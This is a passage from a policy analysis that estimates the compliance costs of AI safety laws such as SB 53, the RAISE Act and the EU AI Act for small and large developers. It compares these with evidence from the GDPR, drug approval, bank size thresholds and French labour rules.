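| Federal reporting rule, Claude's estimate | 1,140 | $64,300 | $168,700 | $1.1m |
| Early RAISE text, first year | 1,070–2,810 | $60,300–$158,500 | $158,400–$415,900 | $1.1m–$2.8m |
| Early RAISE text, later years | 280–1,600 | $15,800–$90,200 | $41,400–$236,800 | $0.3m–$1.6m |

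Wages are more uncertain than hours, but neither uncertainty is large enough to make compliance a major cost for a leading developer. The highest figure in the table is 0.28 per cent of the $1 billion a company must have spent to count as large under the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

Official papers on the laws that did pass are less helpful. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that each large developer pays a proportionate share towards New York's disclosure programme, so the amount depends on the regulator's budget and on how many companies split the bill. The European Union's code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, gives no price either, saying only that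 assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

### Europe's figures for quality management

Critics of the AI Act often say that compliance will cost a small company €400,000. The number comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for general-purpose models are in a different part of the Act. Suppliers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company designs, tests and corrects its products. The study estimated the cost when an outside body audits those procedures.

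The estimate comes from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of the 11 respondents at a later workshop considered his numbers the most realistic available. Setting up a quality management system and getting one product approved would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and maintaining the system would cost €71,400 a year. Adding the first year's maintenance to the top of the range gives €401,450. A company that already had a quality management system would pay between €117,750 and €174,800 to upgrade it and get the product approved.

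For companies with fewer than 100 employees, the study used the formula

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (number of employees / 100)

It treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed, along with all of the annual upkeep. By this formula, a company with 50 employees would pay between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year, only about a fifth less than a company with 100. A company with ten employees would pay between €177,000 and €252,000, which is at least €17,000 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at the company with 100. The European Commission study accepts that the upfront cost may be too high for small companies and "could effectively impose an entry barrier".

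CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a quality management system would cost a company up to €400,000, most of it a one-off expense. Voss (2022), a German conservative member of the European Parliament, described €400,000 as the minimum and calculated that it would take 40 per cent of the average small European company's annual profit. Upkeep in later years would take about 7 per cent of the same profit. In reply to similar criticism, CEPS (2021) said that only a company with no quality system at all would pay the full amount.

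The Commission left these costs out of its official assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explained that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures and that including the cost would be "misleading". That may be fair for the industry as a whole, but new companies are the least likely to have a quality system already, so an average over all companies hides the burden that worries critics.

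Voss also objected to the study's wage of €32 an hour, which most of the experts at a 2020 workshop had agreed was too low for AI specialists. A higher wage would raise the total less than proportionally because the study priced the larger items, such as audits, separately. Tripling the wage would add about €134,000 to the first-year cost for a company with 100 employees, an increase of a third to a half.

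Later figures also suggest that the study's cost estimates were too low. It assumed that an approved assessor would charge €400 an hour to review a product's documents. BSI, a British certification company, charges €545 for each extra hour it spends changing a certificate under the Act (BSI 2025). Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The German AI Association, an industry group, puts annual operating costs at €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel, in a study cited by The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

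These sums are substantial for a start-up, and they support the general argument that fixed costs burden small companies more. But they are poor evidence about catastrophic-risk laws, because companies have to pay them based on what their products are used for, however little computation went into them. A company selling recruitment software has to pay them but would have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

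### The Future Society's ratio

Defenders of the laws need to compare the cost of compliance with the cost of developing a model, and The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) does so. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, published the analysis in December, as negotiators were settling the final text of the AI Act, and used it to argue for stricter duties on general-purpose models. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a European Parliament draft that was the most demanding version then under discussion. The estimate was 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 0.07 per cent for one trained with 10^26.

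The cost for the smaller model has three parts. Internal testing would take five extra employees three months. Two of them are researchers paid €424,906 a year, the highest salary that the analysts found in Anthropic's advertisements for such work, and the others earn €200,000. That makes €362,500. An outside evaluation would cost €101,162, which covers ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in fees, the staff who help the evaluators, and a one-in-ten chance of having to repeat the evaluation. Documentation and a quality management system would add €360,000. The ratio is therefore

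(€362,500 + €101,162 + €360,000) / (€60,683,754 + €823,662) = €823,662 / €61,507,416 ≈ 1.34%

The €360,000 is about €30,000 for documentation and €330,000 for the quality system. The Future Society took the €330,000 from the Commission's assessment, so 40 per cent of its compliance cost estimate is based on Cobbaert's medical device example. It reasoned that general-purpose models are more complex than medical devices but the draft's requirements for them were looser.

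The denominator, the investment in the model, affects the result more. Of the €60.7 million invested in the smaller model, €41.4 million is for staff, €13.5 million for AI chips, €5.8 million for other hardware and €0.1 million for electricity. The Future Society estimated the staff cost by halving what OpenAI spent on employees in 2022, assuming that half of them worked on GPT-4. It used the same amount for models of every size, so half of OpenAI's payroll makes up two-thirds of the investment in a model with about a twentieth of GPT-4's computation.

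The analysts estimated that GPT-4 required 25,000 chips at $12,500 each and reduced the total in proportion to the computation. They counted the full purchase price, even though a company can reuse its chips for the next model or sell them. They argued that capital is the real obstacle for developers, and that cloud providers often did not have enough connected chips to rent for a large training run.

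How good that argument is depends on the size of the model. A modern chip can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes

10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

which is fewer than 1,000 chips for a month. A start-up can rent that many. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 96,000 chips for a month, and a company that needs those will usually have to buy them or sign a long contract.

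The choice of denominator can greatly change how large a compliance cost appears. The European Commission study put the yearly cost of complying with the high-risk rules at roughly €30,000 for an average AI product, or 17 per cent of the investment, DataGuidance reports. The Future Society's figure is 27 times larger in euros but less than a tenth as large as a percentage, because it is compared with a model worth €61 million rather than a product worth €170,000.

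### A lean firm that rents its chips

Consider a start-up that employs ten people at €200,000 each and rents its chips for €2 an hour. The Future Society made no such calculation, and the staffing and the price are assumptions chosen for illustration. The price is close to the $2 an hour at which the Chinese developer DeepSeek valued its chip time in 2024. The start-up spends €1.4 million on chips and €2 million on staff to train a model with 10^24 FLOP in a year. If it also had to pay The Future Society's €823,662, compliance would take up

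€0.82m / (€1.39m + €2m + €0.82m) ≈ 20%

of its spending. Most of the change comes from combining the two assumptions. With rented chips and The Future Society's payroll, the share is 1.9 per cent. With ten employees and bought hardware, it is 3.7 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger models, with 30 employees at 10^25 FLOP and 100 at 10^26.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | Share in The Future Society's estimate | Share for the lean firm | Law that applies just above this size |
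| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.82m | 1.34% | 20% | EU basic duties |
| 10^25 FLOP | €0.98m | 0.42% | 5% | EU full duties |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.41m | 0.07% | 0.9% | EU full duties and the American state laws |

None of the American state laws covers a model of 10^24 FLOP, and in the EU its developer has only the basic duties, which do not include safety evaluations or a quality management system. These laws therefore do not impose the 20 per cent cost, which would be a serious barrier to entry if they did. If documentation costs the €30,000 that The Future Society allowed, it is 0.9 per cent of the lean firm's spending. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, and if those tasks tripled the cost, the share would be 2.6 per cent.

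The figure of 5 per cent matters more because a company just above 10^25 FLOP must meet the full European duties, whatever its revenue. It is also more than ten times The Future Society's ratio for a model of that size. If a developer uses as much computation for experiments and failed runs as for the final run, its total spending would be higher and the share would fall to less than 3 per cent. If the estimate of $3.5 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP is right, the share would rise to nearly 10 per cent. The final Act also differs from the draft that The Future Society priced. For example, it requires developers to protect the largest models against theft, and the estimate does not include that cost.

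In economic theory, a company enters a market only if it expects at least to break even, so an extra 5 per cent in costs would deter only a company that expected to do little better than that. The effect per company is small but not negligible, because some start-ups do raise money on weak prospects. At the American threshold, even the lean firm's share is below 1 per cent, and the state laws require less than the European draft did.

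### What chips and researchers cost now

Estimates of what it costs to train a model of a given size vary widely. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at roughly $100 million in 2023, which implies about $10 million for 10^25. The Future Society's figure for 10^25 is €234 million. Some of these amounts cover the chip time for one training run, and others include buying the hardware or paying the staff. A compliance cost of €1 million is less than half a per cent of the largest estimate and about a tenth of the smallest.

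If computing halved in price and nothing else changed, the lean firm's share at 10^25 FLOP would rise from about 5 to 7 per cent.

However, cheaper computing has not made it cheaper to compete with frontier companies, because they have spent the savings on more computing. Meta's capital spending came to about $72 billion in 2025, much of it for data centres and the equipment inside them. The highest compliance cost in The Future Society's analysis, €1.41 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, is about 0.002 per cent of Meta's spending. A new company does not need to match Meta's whole budget, much of which goes towards serving billions of users, but it does have to compete with Meta for chips and electricity.

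A smaller developer also has to compete for researchers. The €424,906 salary that looked like top pay in 2023 no longer does. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would pay for compliance on more than 60 of the largest models in The Future Society's analysis. Few researchers get offers like that, and Altman had an interest in portraying a rival as desperate. But ordinary pay at the leading companies is still far more than most start-ups can afford without giving away a lot of their stock.

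High salaries for researchers also raise the cost of compliance, because safety evaluators are hired from the same pool. If evaluators' wages were three times what The Future Society assumed, internal testing for a model of 10^26 FLOP would cost €1.9 million, and total compliance would cost €2.7 million, or 0.14 per cent of the investment. For companies of that size, the defenders' argument that compliance costs little compared with chips and salaries holds under any plausible assumption about wages.

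### What the estimates leave out

Delay is probably the largest omission. The European Commission study calls late entry to the market "a major opportunity cost" but does not estimate it. The Future Society counts the wages of the people who do the testing but not those of the employees who wait for it to finish. It assumes that internal testing of a model at 10^25 FLOP takes four months. If the lean firm could not release the model during that time, it would pay its 30 employees another €2 million, and compliance's share of its spending would rise from 5 to 13 per cent. A company would avoid much of this if it tested its model during training or had planned to spend several months on testing anyway.

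Small companies that have dealt with approval systems report much larger costs. In *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, Wu and Liu (2023) describe their own start-up, PerceptIn, which makes small driverless vehicles. For a trial in a European city, it planned on 20 working days to satisfy the regulators and needed 400, because each answer from its engineers led to more questions. The cost rose from $10,000 to $200,000. In Japan, it spent two years and $500,000 on preparation and marketing to win officials' confidence. Compliance averaged $344,000 per project, 2.3 times what the company spent on research and development.

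Wu and Liu run the company, so they have a stake in this account. Some of the marketing would presumably have been useful anyway. Driverless vehicles also need permission to use public roads, so the case has little relevance to a law that requires developers to publish a safety plan. It is more relevant to prior approval, where officials could also keep asking questions.

Estimates in hours also exclude liability. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected that the early RAISE text made developers responsible for harm from other people's misuse of their models, and called this standard "potentially unmanageable". The coalition also expected checks before release to slow developers' rapid cycle of testing and improvement. Liability and delay could each cost more than the paperwork, but the bill's opponents did not estimate either, and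 New York has since replaced the text they criticised.

Complying with several states' laws costs more than complying with one, though not in proportion. Suppose the first law takes 2,810 hours, the top of Rinehart's range, and each further law takes a fifth of that because the company can reuse most of its documents. Three states would then take about 3,900 hours, or $580,000 at $148 an hour. Fifty states would take about 30,000 hours, or $4.5 million. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that, but if the rules kept changing, it would be a real burden for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

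Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, accepts part of this objection. "If 50 states have 50 different rules forever, that is not good," he said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025). He argued that states should experiment first and Congress should then adopt what works. So far, the states' laws are similar enough that a company can handle most of the differences by following the strictest rule.

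Independent audits, which Illinois will require, will cost more than the paperwork. As a rough guide, The Future Society prices an outside evaluation of a 10^26 FLOP model at €410,201, assuming that nine in ten such models fail the first time. Checking whether a company follows its own framework, as auditors will in Illinois, may take less time than testing the model. Four embedded evaluators at €424,906 each would cost €1.7 million a year, more than The Future Society's total estimate for a model of that size.

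*Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a UK government study, argues that adding up compliance costs is a sensible start but leaves out how unevenly they fall on small companies, how much of them customers end up paying, and how uncertainty affects the market. A total that ten large companies could easily absorb could wipe out the profits of a hundred small ones.

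### How far AI could cut the cost

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will do much of this work. Its two authors usually disagree about whether to regulate AI more strictly, but they agree that better AI systems will make many rules cheaper to follow. AI agents could run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models, watch for incidents, draft the reports and answer regulators' questions. The estimates in hours all assume that people do this work.

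Small companies could benefit considerably, because they could rent the same AI tools as their larger competitors instead of hiring a compliance department. If AI halved the lean firm's compliance cost at 10^25 FLOP, the share would fall from 4.7 to 2.4 per cent. If the price of computing also halved, the share would be 3.7 per cent, because automation would lower it by more than cheaper chips would raise it. The leading developers might still have an advantage if they kept their best models for internal use.

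Automation would not remove every compliance burden. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, and some safety tests depend on people trying to misuse a model in ways its developers have not thought of. Waiting periods are the clearest example, because if a law forbids a company to release a model's weights for six months, the company must wait six months however quickly an AI system completes the forms. Automation therefore helps most with disclosure laws, which are already the cheapest to comply with, and least with the approval rules that would be hardest on a small developer.

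The paper's main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can handle most of the work of complying with it. One example is a rule against exporting certain models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The rule would take effect only after the Commerce Secretary had found an automated test that any covered company could use for no more than $10,000 per model, with false-positive and false-negative rates of no more than 1 per cent. A compute threshold exempts small companies, but a start-up pays the full cost of compliance once it crosses the threshold. A trigger would limit that cost for every company, including one that had just crossed.

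Such a clause would also make public safety depend on progress in compliance software. The paper acknowledges that a dangerous ability might appear before anyone had built a cheap and reliable test for it, and the law would take effect too late. Legislators would have to decide who may sell the approved tool. If only one company did, it could charge start-ups a high price, so the paper suggests that regulators might wait until several suppliers qualify. It also raises the possibility of subsidising the tool for smaller developers, as a government could already do for ordinary audits.

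## What earlier regulation did to smaller firms

Most estimates of what AI laws will cost are forecasts, but economists can study what companies did after older regulations took effect. Critics most often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union passed in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use the data, and face fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

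The GDPR applies to businesses of any size, from a bakery with a customer list to Google, and to foreign companies that sell to Europeans. The AI disclosure laws have thresholds that limit them to a handful of developers. Evidence that the GDPR hurt small firms therefore mainly shows what could happen if legislators dropped those thresholds.

### Venture capital after the GDPR

The figure critics quote most often is a 26 per cent fall in European venture capital deals. It comes from *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. They used data on deals from January 2014 to April 2019 and a method called difference-in-differences:

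effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

The change in the US serves as an estimate of what would have happened in Europe without the law. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the US. The fall was 30.3 per cent for ventures up to three years old and about 31 per cent for those that relied more on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. This pattern supports the critics, since the law seems to have done most harm to new companies and to those it regulated most closely.

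The main weakness is that investors can move money between the two regions. Suppose each has 1,000 deals a month, and the law leads investors to move 100 of them from Europe to America. European deals have fallen by 10 per cent, but by 18 per cent relative to American deals. Johnson (2023) discusses this problem in his review of the GDPR literature, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, and warns that any separate economic shock to Europe after May 2018 would bias many of the studies. The venture capital data cover less than a year of enforcement, and the effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

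Critics sometimes leave out these limits. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) says that venture investment in European technology firms has fallen by 26 per cent relative to the United States since the GDPR. This presents a first-year fall in the number of deals as a lasting fall in investment. ITIF also cites a cumulative transatlantic investment gap of $1.21 trillion, but it starts counting in 2015, before the EU had passed the law.

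Jin and Wagman have since returned to the subject with a stronger design in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), which also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. If American investors had simply lost interest in Europe, both kinds of industry should have suffered. In the data-heavy European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by a relative 19.2 per cent. This makes it more likely that the GDPR caused part of the original fall. The 19.2 per cent figure covers only some deals, so it does not replace the 26 per cent figure. These data also end in 2019.

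One explanation INFORMS gives is that investors did not know how regulators in different countries would interpret the GDPR. Investors in AI start-ups could have the same worry about AI regulation. But the ventures that lost most under the GDPR had to comply with it themselves, so the studies provide little evidence of how investors view companies that a law exempts.

### Suppliers to websites

Websites rely on outside suppliers to place advertisements, host videos and count visitors. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, with software that repeatedly visited each site posing as a user in France. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 per cent and had mostly kept the big ones. Concentration,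 a measure of how far a few suppliers dominate the market, rose by 17 per cent.

| Change from before enforcement | After one week | At the end of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

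The 17 per cent increase that critics cite had disappeared within about seven months. An increase lasted only in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The recovery is hard to interpret because websites had been adding suppliers for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show how many the websites would have added without the law. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw little risk in doing so. The short-run figures are more reliable, because three-quarters of the fall in websites' use of suppliers came within two days of the deadline.

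The concentration came mostly from websites' choices about which suppliers to drop, rather than from suppliers' compliance costs. Websites may have kept Google and Facebook because those companies offered better products or seemed legally safer. A small AI developer could lose business in the same way even if a law exempted it, because a cautious bank might prefer a supplier with a published safety framework. However, the effect should be weaker, because a website could break the GDPR by sharing data with the wrong supplier, whereas SB 53 does not penalise a bank for buying from an exempt developer. The exception would be if a liability law made customers responsible for the models they use.

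### Apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effects anyone has attributed to the GDPR. It covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, tracked every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 per cent.

Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the fall in new apps may have done more harm than their loss. Developers seem unable to tell in advance which apps will succeed, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total. If they could tell, a costly law would discourage only the weak ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32 per cent. AI start-ups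 are probably just as unpredictable, so critics have a point that a rule which deters only doubtful ventures may still prevent some very good ones.

The study's weakness is that it compares the market before and after the law without a control group of apps the law didn't cover. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, argue that it measured a clean-up by Google rather than the law's effect. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was removing outdated apps and copies of other apps at the time. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar collapse. Europe also provided less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue, which makes it hard to believe that a European law alone removed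 a third of the world's apps.

This reply is convincing about the apps that disappeared but less so about the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. The decline began before May 2018 on both stores, though, which they think happened because developers were anticipating the law. Apple had also tightened its rules in 2017 against apps built from templates, and the market may have been maturing.

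A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 said they had decided against launching an app they had already developed. The survey could not include developers who had left the business. The law evidently stopped some products, but neither the survey nor the count of apps compares large companies with small ones. The study is therefore evidence that regulation can reduce entry, but it offers little evidence on whether regulation favours incumbents.

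### How much of this was compliance cost

Johnson concludes from his review that most studies find greater harm to smaller firms. In Britain, for example, sectors that the data protection authority investigated more often had 12 per cent less entry and 13 per cent more exit than other sectors. But in a survey of German firms, larger companies seemed more likely than smaller ones to say that data protection had complicated their innovation, though they were also more likely to say it had helped.

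Uneven enforcement makes all these results harder to interpret. Many small companies did not fully comply, and the biggest fines went to Amazon, Meta and Google. The studies measure the effect of the law as companies actually followed it, and strict enforcement might have hurt small firms more.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records of companies' use of Microsoft's cloud service to estimate the cost of the GDPR. European firms cut the data they stored by 26 per cent compared with similar American firms, which is consistent with the law raising the cost of data by 22 per cent. But data make up so little of most firms' spending that total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

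Defenders of the AI laws make the same argument when they compare compliance costs with spending on chips. A cost increase of 0.6 per cent or less seems too small to lead investors to make a quarter fewer deals. Perhaps start-ups faced much higher costs than the average cloud customer, or investors feared fines and uncertainty more than the cost of compliance. Either way, a low average cost does not rule out a large effect on new companies.

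### Compliance costs by size of firm

The most thorough study of compliance costs by firm size, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), covers American regulation of every kind. It uses official descriptions of 19,636 work tasks to estimate how much of each occupation consists of complying with rules. It then combines these estimates with a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wages that pays for such work. The average was 1.34 per cent by a narrow definition and 3.33 per cent by a broad one that included tax compliance.

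The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, and then falls. At the peak it is about 47 per cent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than in the largest. Compliance is therefore not purely a fixed cost, which would take the largest share of wages in the smallest firms.

Small firms might spend less on compliance because the law exempts them, or because inspectors rarely visit and they ignore the rules. To tell which, Trebbi and colleagues looked at how firms responded when federal agencies added requirements and when agencies hired more enforcement staff. Compliance tasks that grew mainly with new requirements, rather than with enforcement, accounted for 97 per cent of the spending gap between the smallest firms and those with around 500 employees. Exemptions and lighter rules for small firms are therefore the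 more likely explanation. Above 500 employees, firms can bear fixed costs more easily because they can give the work to specialists who do it more efficiently.

This is good evidence for the defenders' view that exemptions can outweigh the disadvantage of being small. Critics can point to mid-sized firms, which are too large for the exemptions but too small to have an efficient compliance department. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer whose revenue has just passed $500 million. It has the same duties as Google under SB 53 without Google's legal staff, although complying still costs little relative to its revenue.

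The study covers only existing firms, so it cannot show how many founders gave up. It also leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up procedures, which a new company has to pay. It does not count profits lost to delay or fees for outside lawyers and consultants. Industry surveys put spending on outside advisers at 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but a company with 20 employees probably relies more on advisers.

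Firms that operated in several states spent a larger share of their wage bill on compliance than single-state firms of the same size. This supports the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, though the AI laws passed so far are more alike than most state regulations are.

### Drug approval

Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the agency's approval. The old system resembled the AI proposals that would let officials stop a release in an emergency, while the system that replaced it is closer to the MONITOR Act.

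A 1990 study by the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the effects on drug companies of different sizes. Trebbi and colleagues cite it as evidence of large harm to small firms. The smallest companies' research became far less productive. Large companies' research suffered moderately, but they gained more in sales from the weaker competition than they lost. Critics of AI licensing predict this outcome, and the study is their best historical evidence. However, the evidence is weaker because other things changed at the same time. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made doctors and manufacturers more careful even without a new law.

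An approval process can put the first company to develop a product at a disadvantage. Ariel Dora Stern, then at Harvard Business School, studied high-risk medical devices, which also need the FDA's permission. In a 2017 paper she found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than companies that followed with similar ones. Reviews became faster once the agency had published guidelines on what it expected. Small firms were less likely to go first, which is consistent with delays hurting them most, though they may also have lacked money for the research.

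An AI start-up is usually trying to catch up with existing models. If reviewers of AI models behave like reviewers of devices, OpenAI or Anthropic will face the longest delays, and the start-up will benefit from what the reviewers have learned. The start-up would lose this advantage if it tried something new, such as a different training method that reviewers did not know how to test.

Drug approval is very expensive, yet small biotechnology companies now discover a large share of new medicines. Investors pay for years of trials because a patent will protect a successful drug from copies, and many of these companies sell or license their drugs to a large manufacturer before the trials end. AI developers have no comparable protection, since a rival may match a new model within months. If small AI developers also responded to an approval law by selling to large companies such as Google or Microsoft,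 there would still be plenty of start-ups but fewer independent competitors.

The effect on AI developers would probably not be the same size as the effect on drug companies. A clinical trial takes years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients, while evaluators can run most tests of an AI model in days or weeks. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a full application. It waives the fee for a small company's first one, but the company still has to pay for the trials and wait for the result. A similar waiver in an AI law would not reduce what small developers lose through delay.

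### Banks and size thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, gave larger banks heavier duties. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to test each year whether it could survive a recession, and the government capped the fees it could charge shops for debit-card payments. A bank with $50 billion or more also came under stricter Federal Reserve supervision and had to plan how it would be wound down in an orderly way if it failed. In 2018 Congress raised several of the thresholds, some to $250 billion.

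Thresholds like these allow economists to estimate the cost of regulation from what banks do. Suppose a bank would otherwise grow to $10.5 billion but stops at $9.9 billion. If it earns 1 per cent a year on its assets, it is giving up $6 million a year, so it must expect the rules to cost at least that much. Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao applied this logic to American banks in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*. They found that banks held their assets below the thresholds, which implied costs that were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

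This result supports the critics' point that a threshold discourages growth among companies just below it, which are the ones most likely to challenge the leaders. It also gives defenders good reason to be wary of cost estimates from the companies that will have to pay. One weakness of the method is that it relies on a model of how large each bank would have become without the rules. The method also cannot separate paperwork costs from the income lost to the cap on card fees, and the AI disclosure laws have no such cap.

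About 100 new banks opened each year before the financial crisis, but only about three a year did from 2010. Many bankers blamed regulation. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, built a statistical model of entry from data going back to 1976. They estimated that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. The Federal Reserve is itself a bank regulator, and the estimate depends on the assumption that entry would have responded to interest rates as it had in the past. If they are right, regulation could still account for up to a quarter of the decline, which is a serious effect, but attributing the whole decline to regulation would overstate that effect at least fourfold.

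### Firms that stay small

France has the best-known example of firms that avoid growing. Many of its labour laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees, and company records show an unusual number of firms with 49 or slightly fewer. In a 2016 paper on French firms from 1995 to 2007, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated that the laws cost companies above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Some of the cluster probably comes from companies under-reporting their staff, since it is much smaller in payroll data than in tax records.

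Garicano and his co-authors found that small firms gained most from the French rules, because their larger competitors paid the cost and lower demand for workers kept wages down. Workers lost most, and the economy became less productive because good companies stayed too small. This is strong evidence that a size threshold can cause harm, but not the harm that critics of the AI laws describe, since the French rules kept small companies small without driving them out of the market.

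AI developers would find it harder to stay below a revenue threshold than banks do to stay below an asset threshold. A bank growing by 5 per cent a year takes more than four and a half years to go from $8 billion to $10 billion in assets, and can slow down without giving up much. A developer whose revenue triples every year goes from $400 million to $500 million in about ten weeks. It would have to turn away customers to stay below the threshold, and a start-up with investors to satisfy is unlikely to do that to avoid publishing a safety framework.

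Computation is easier to control because a developer decides in advance how large a training run will be. It can stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP if it does not want to publish the report that SB 53 requires above 10^26. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be only weak evidence of avoidance, because efficient developers such as Anthropic often stay below it anyway. To tell avoidance from efficiency, researchers would need to know how much computation developers would have used under a different threshold.

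## Market entry since the first AI safety laws took effect

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has imposed duties on frontier developers since January 2026. Since then, investors have put billions of dollars into new laboratories, and several smaller developers have released large models. Neither the EU nor California is known to have fined anyone under these rules. There is little sign so far that the laws are shutting smaller developers out, but the record is short and a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

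### Who signed the European code

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. Eight of the original signatories were gone, most of them little-known firms such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and three had joined, including the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures. A company that only builds on someone else's model has no need to sign, which seems at least as likely an explanation as the code's burden on small firms.

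Eight of the 21 signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic and large technology or telecoms companies (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Fastweb). The other 13 range from Mistral and Cohere, each worth billions, to Pleias, a Paris start-up that trains small models on openly licensed text. Most of these 13 need only the chapters on transparency and copyright, because the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Their signatures are decent evidence that small firms can manage the paperwork, but provide little evidence about the cost of the safety duties.

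Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the AI Act, and would hold back European companies that build on frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Both companies were wealthy, and xAI's acceptance of the safety chapter counts against blaming catastrophic-risk rules in particular. The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the list of signatories.

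### Delays and withdrawals

There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying or withdrawing a model, or deciding not to train one, and blaming SB 53 or the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Meta withheld its image-capable Llama models from the EU before the Act's duties began, when its main dispute with European regulators was over personal data. Tencent's licences for several of its open-weight Hunyuan models exclude the EU, but they also exclude Britain, which has no comparable law.

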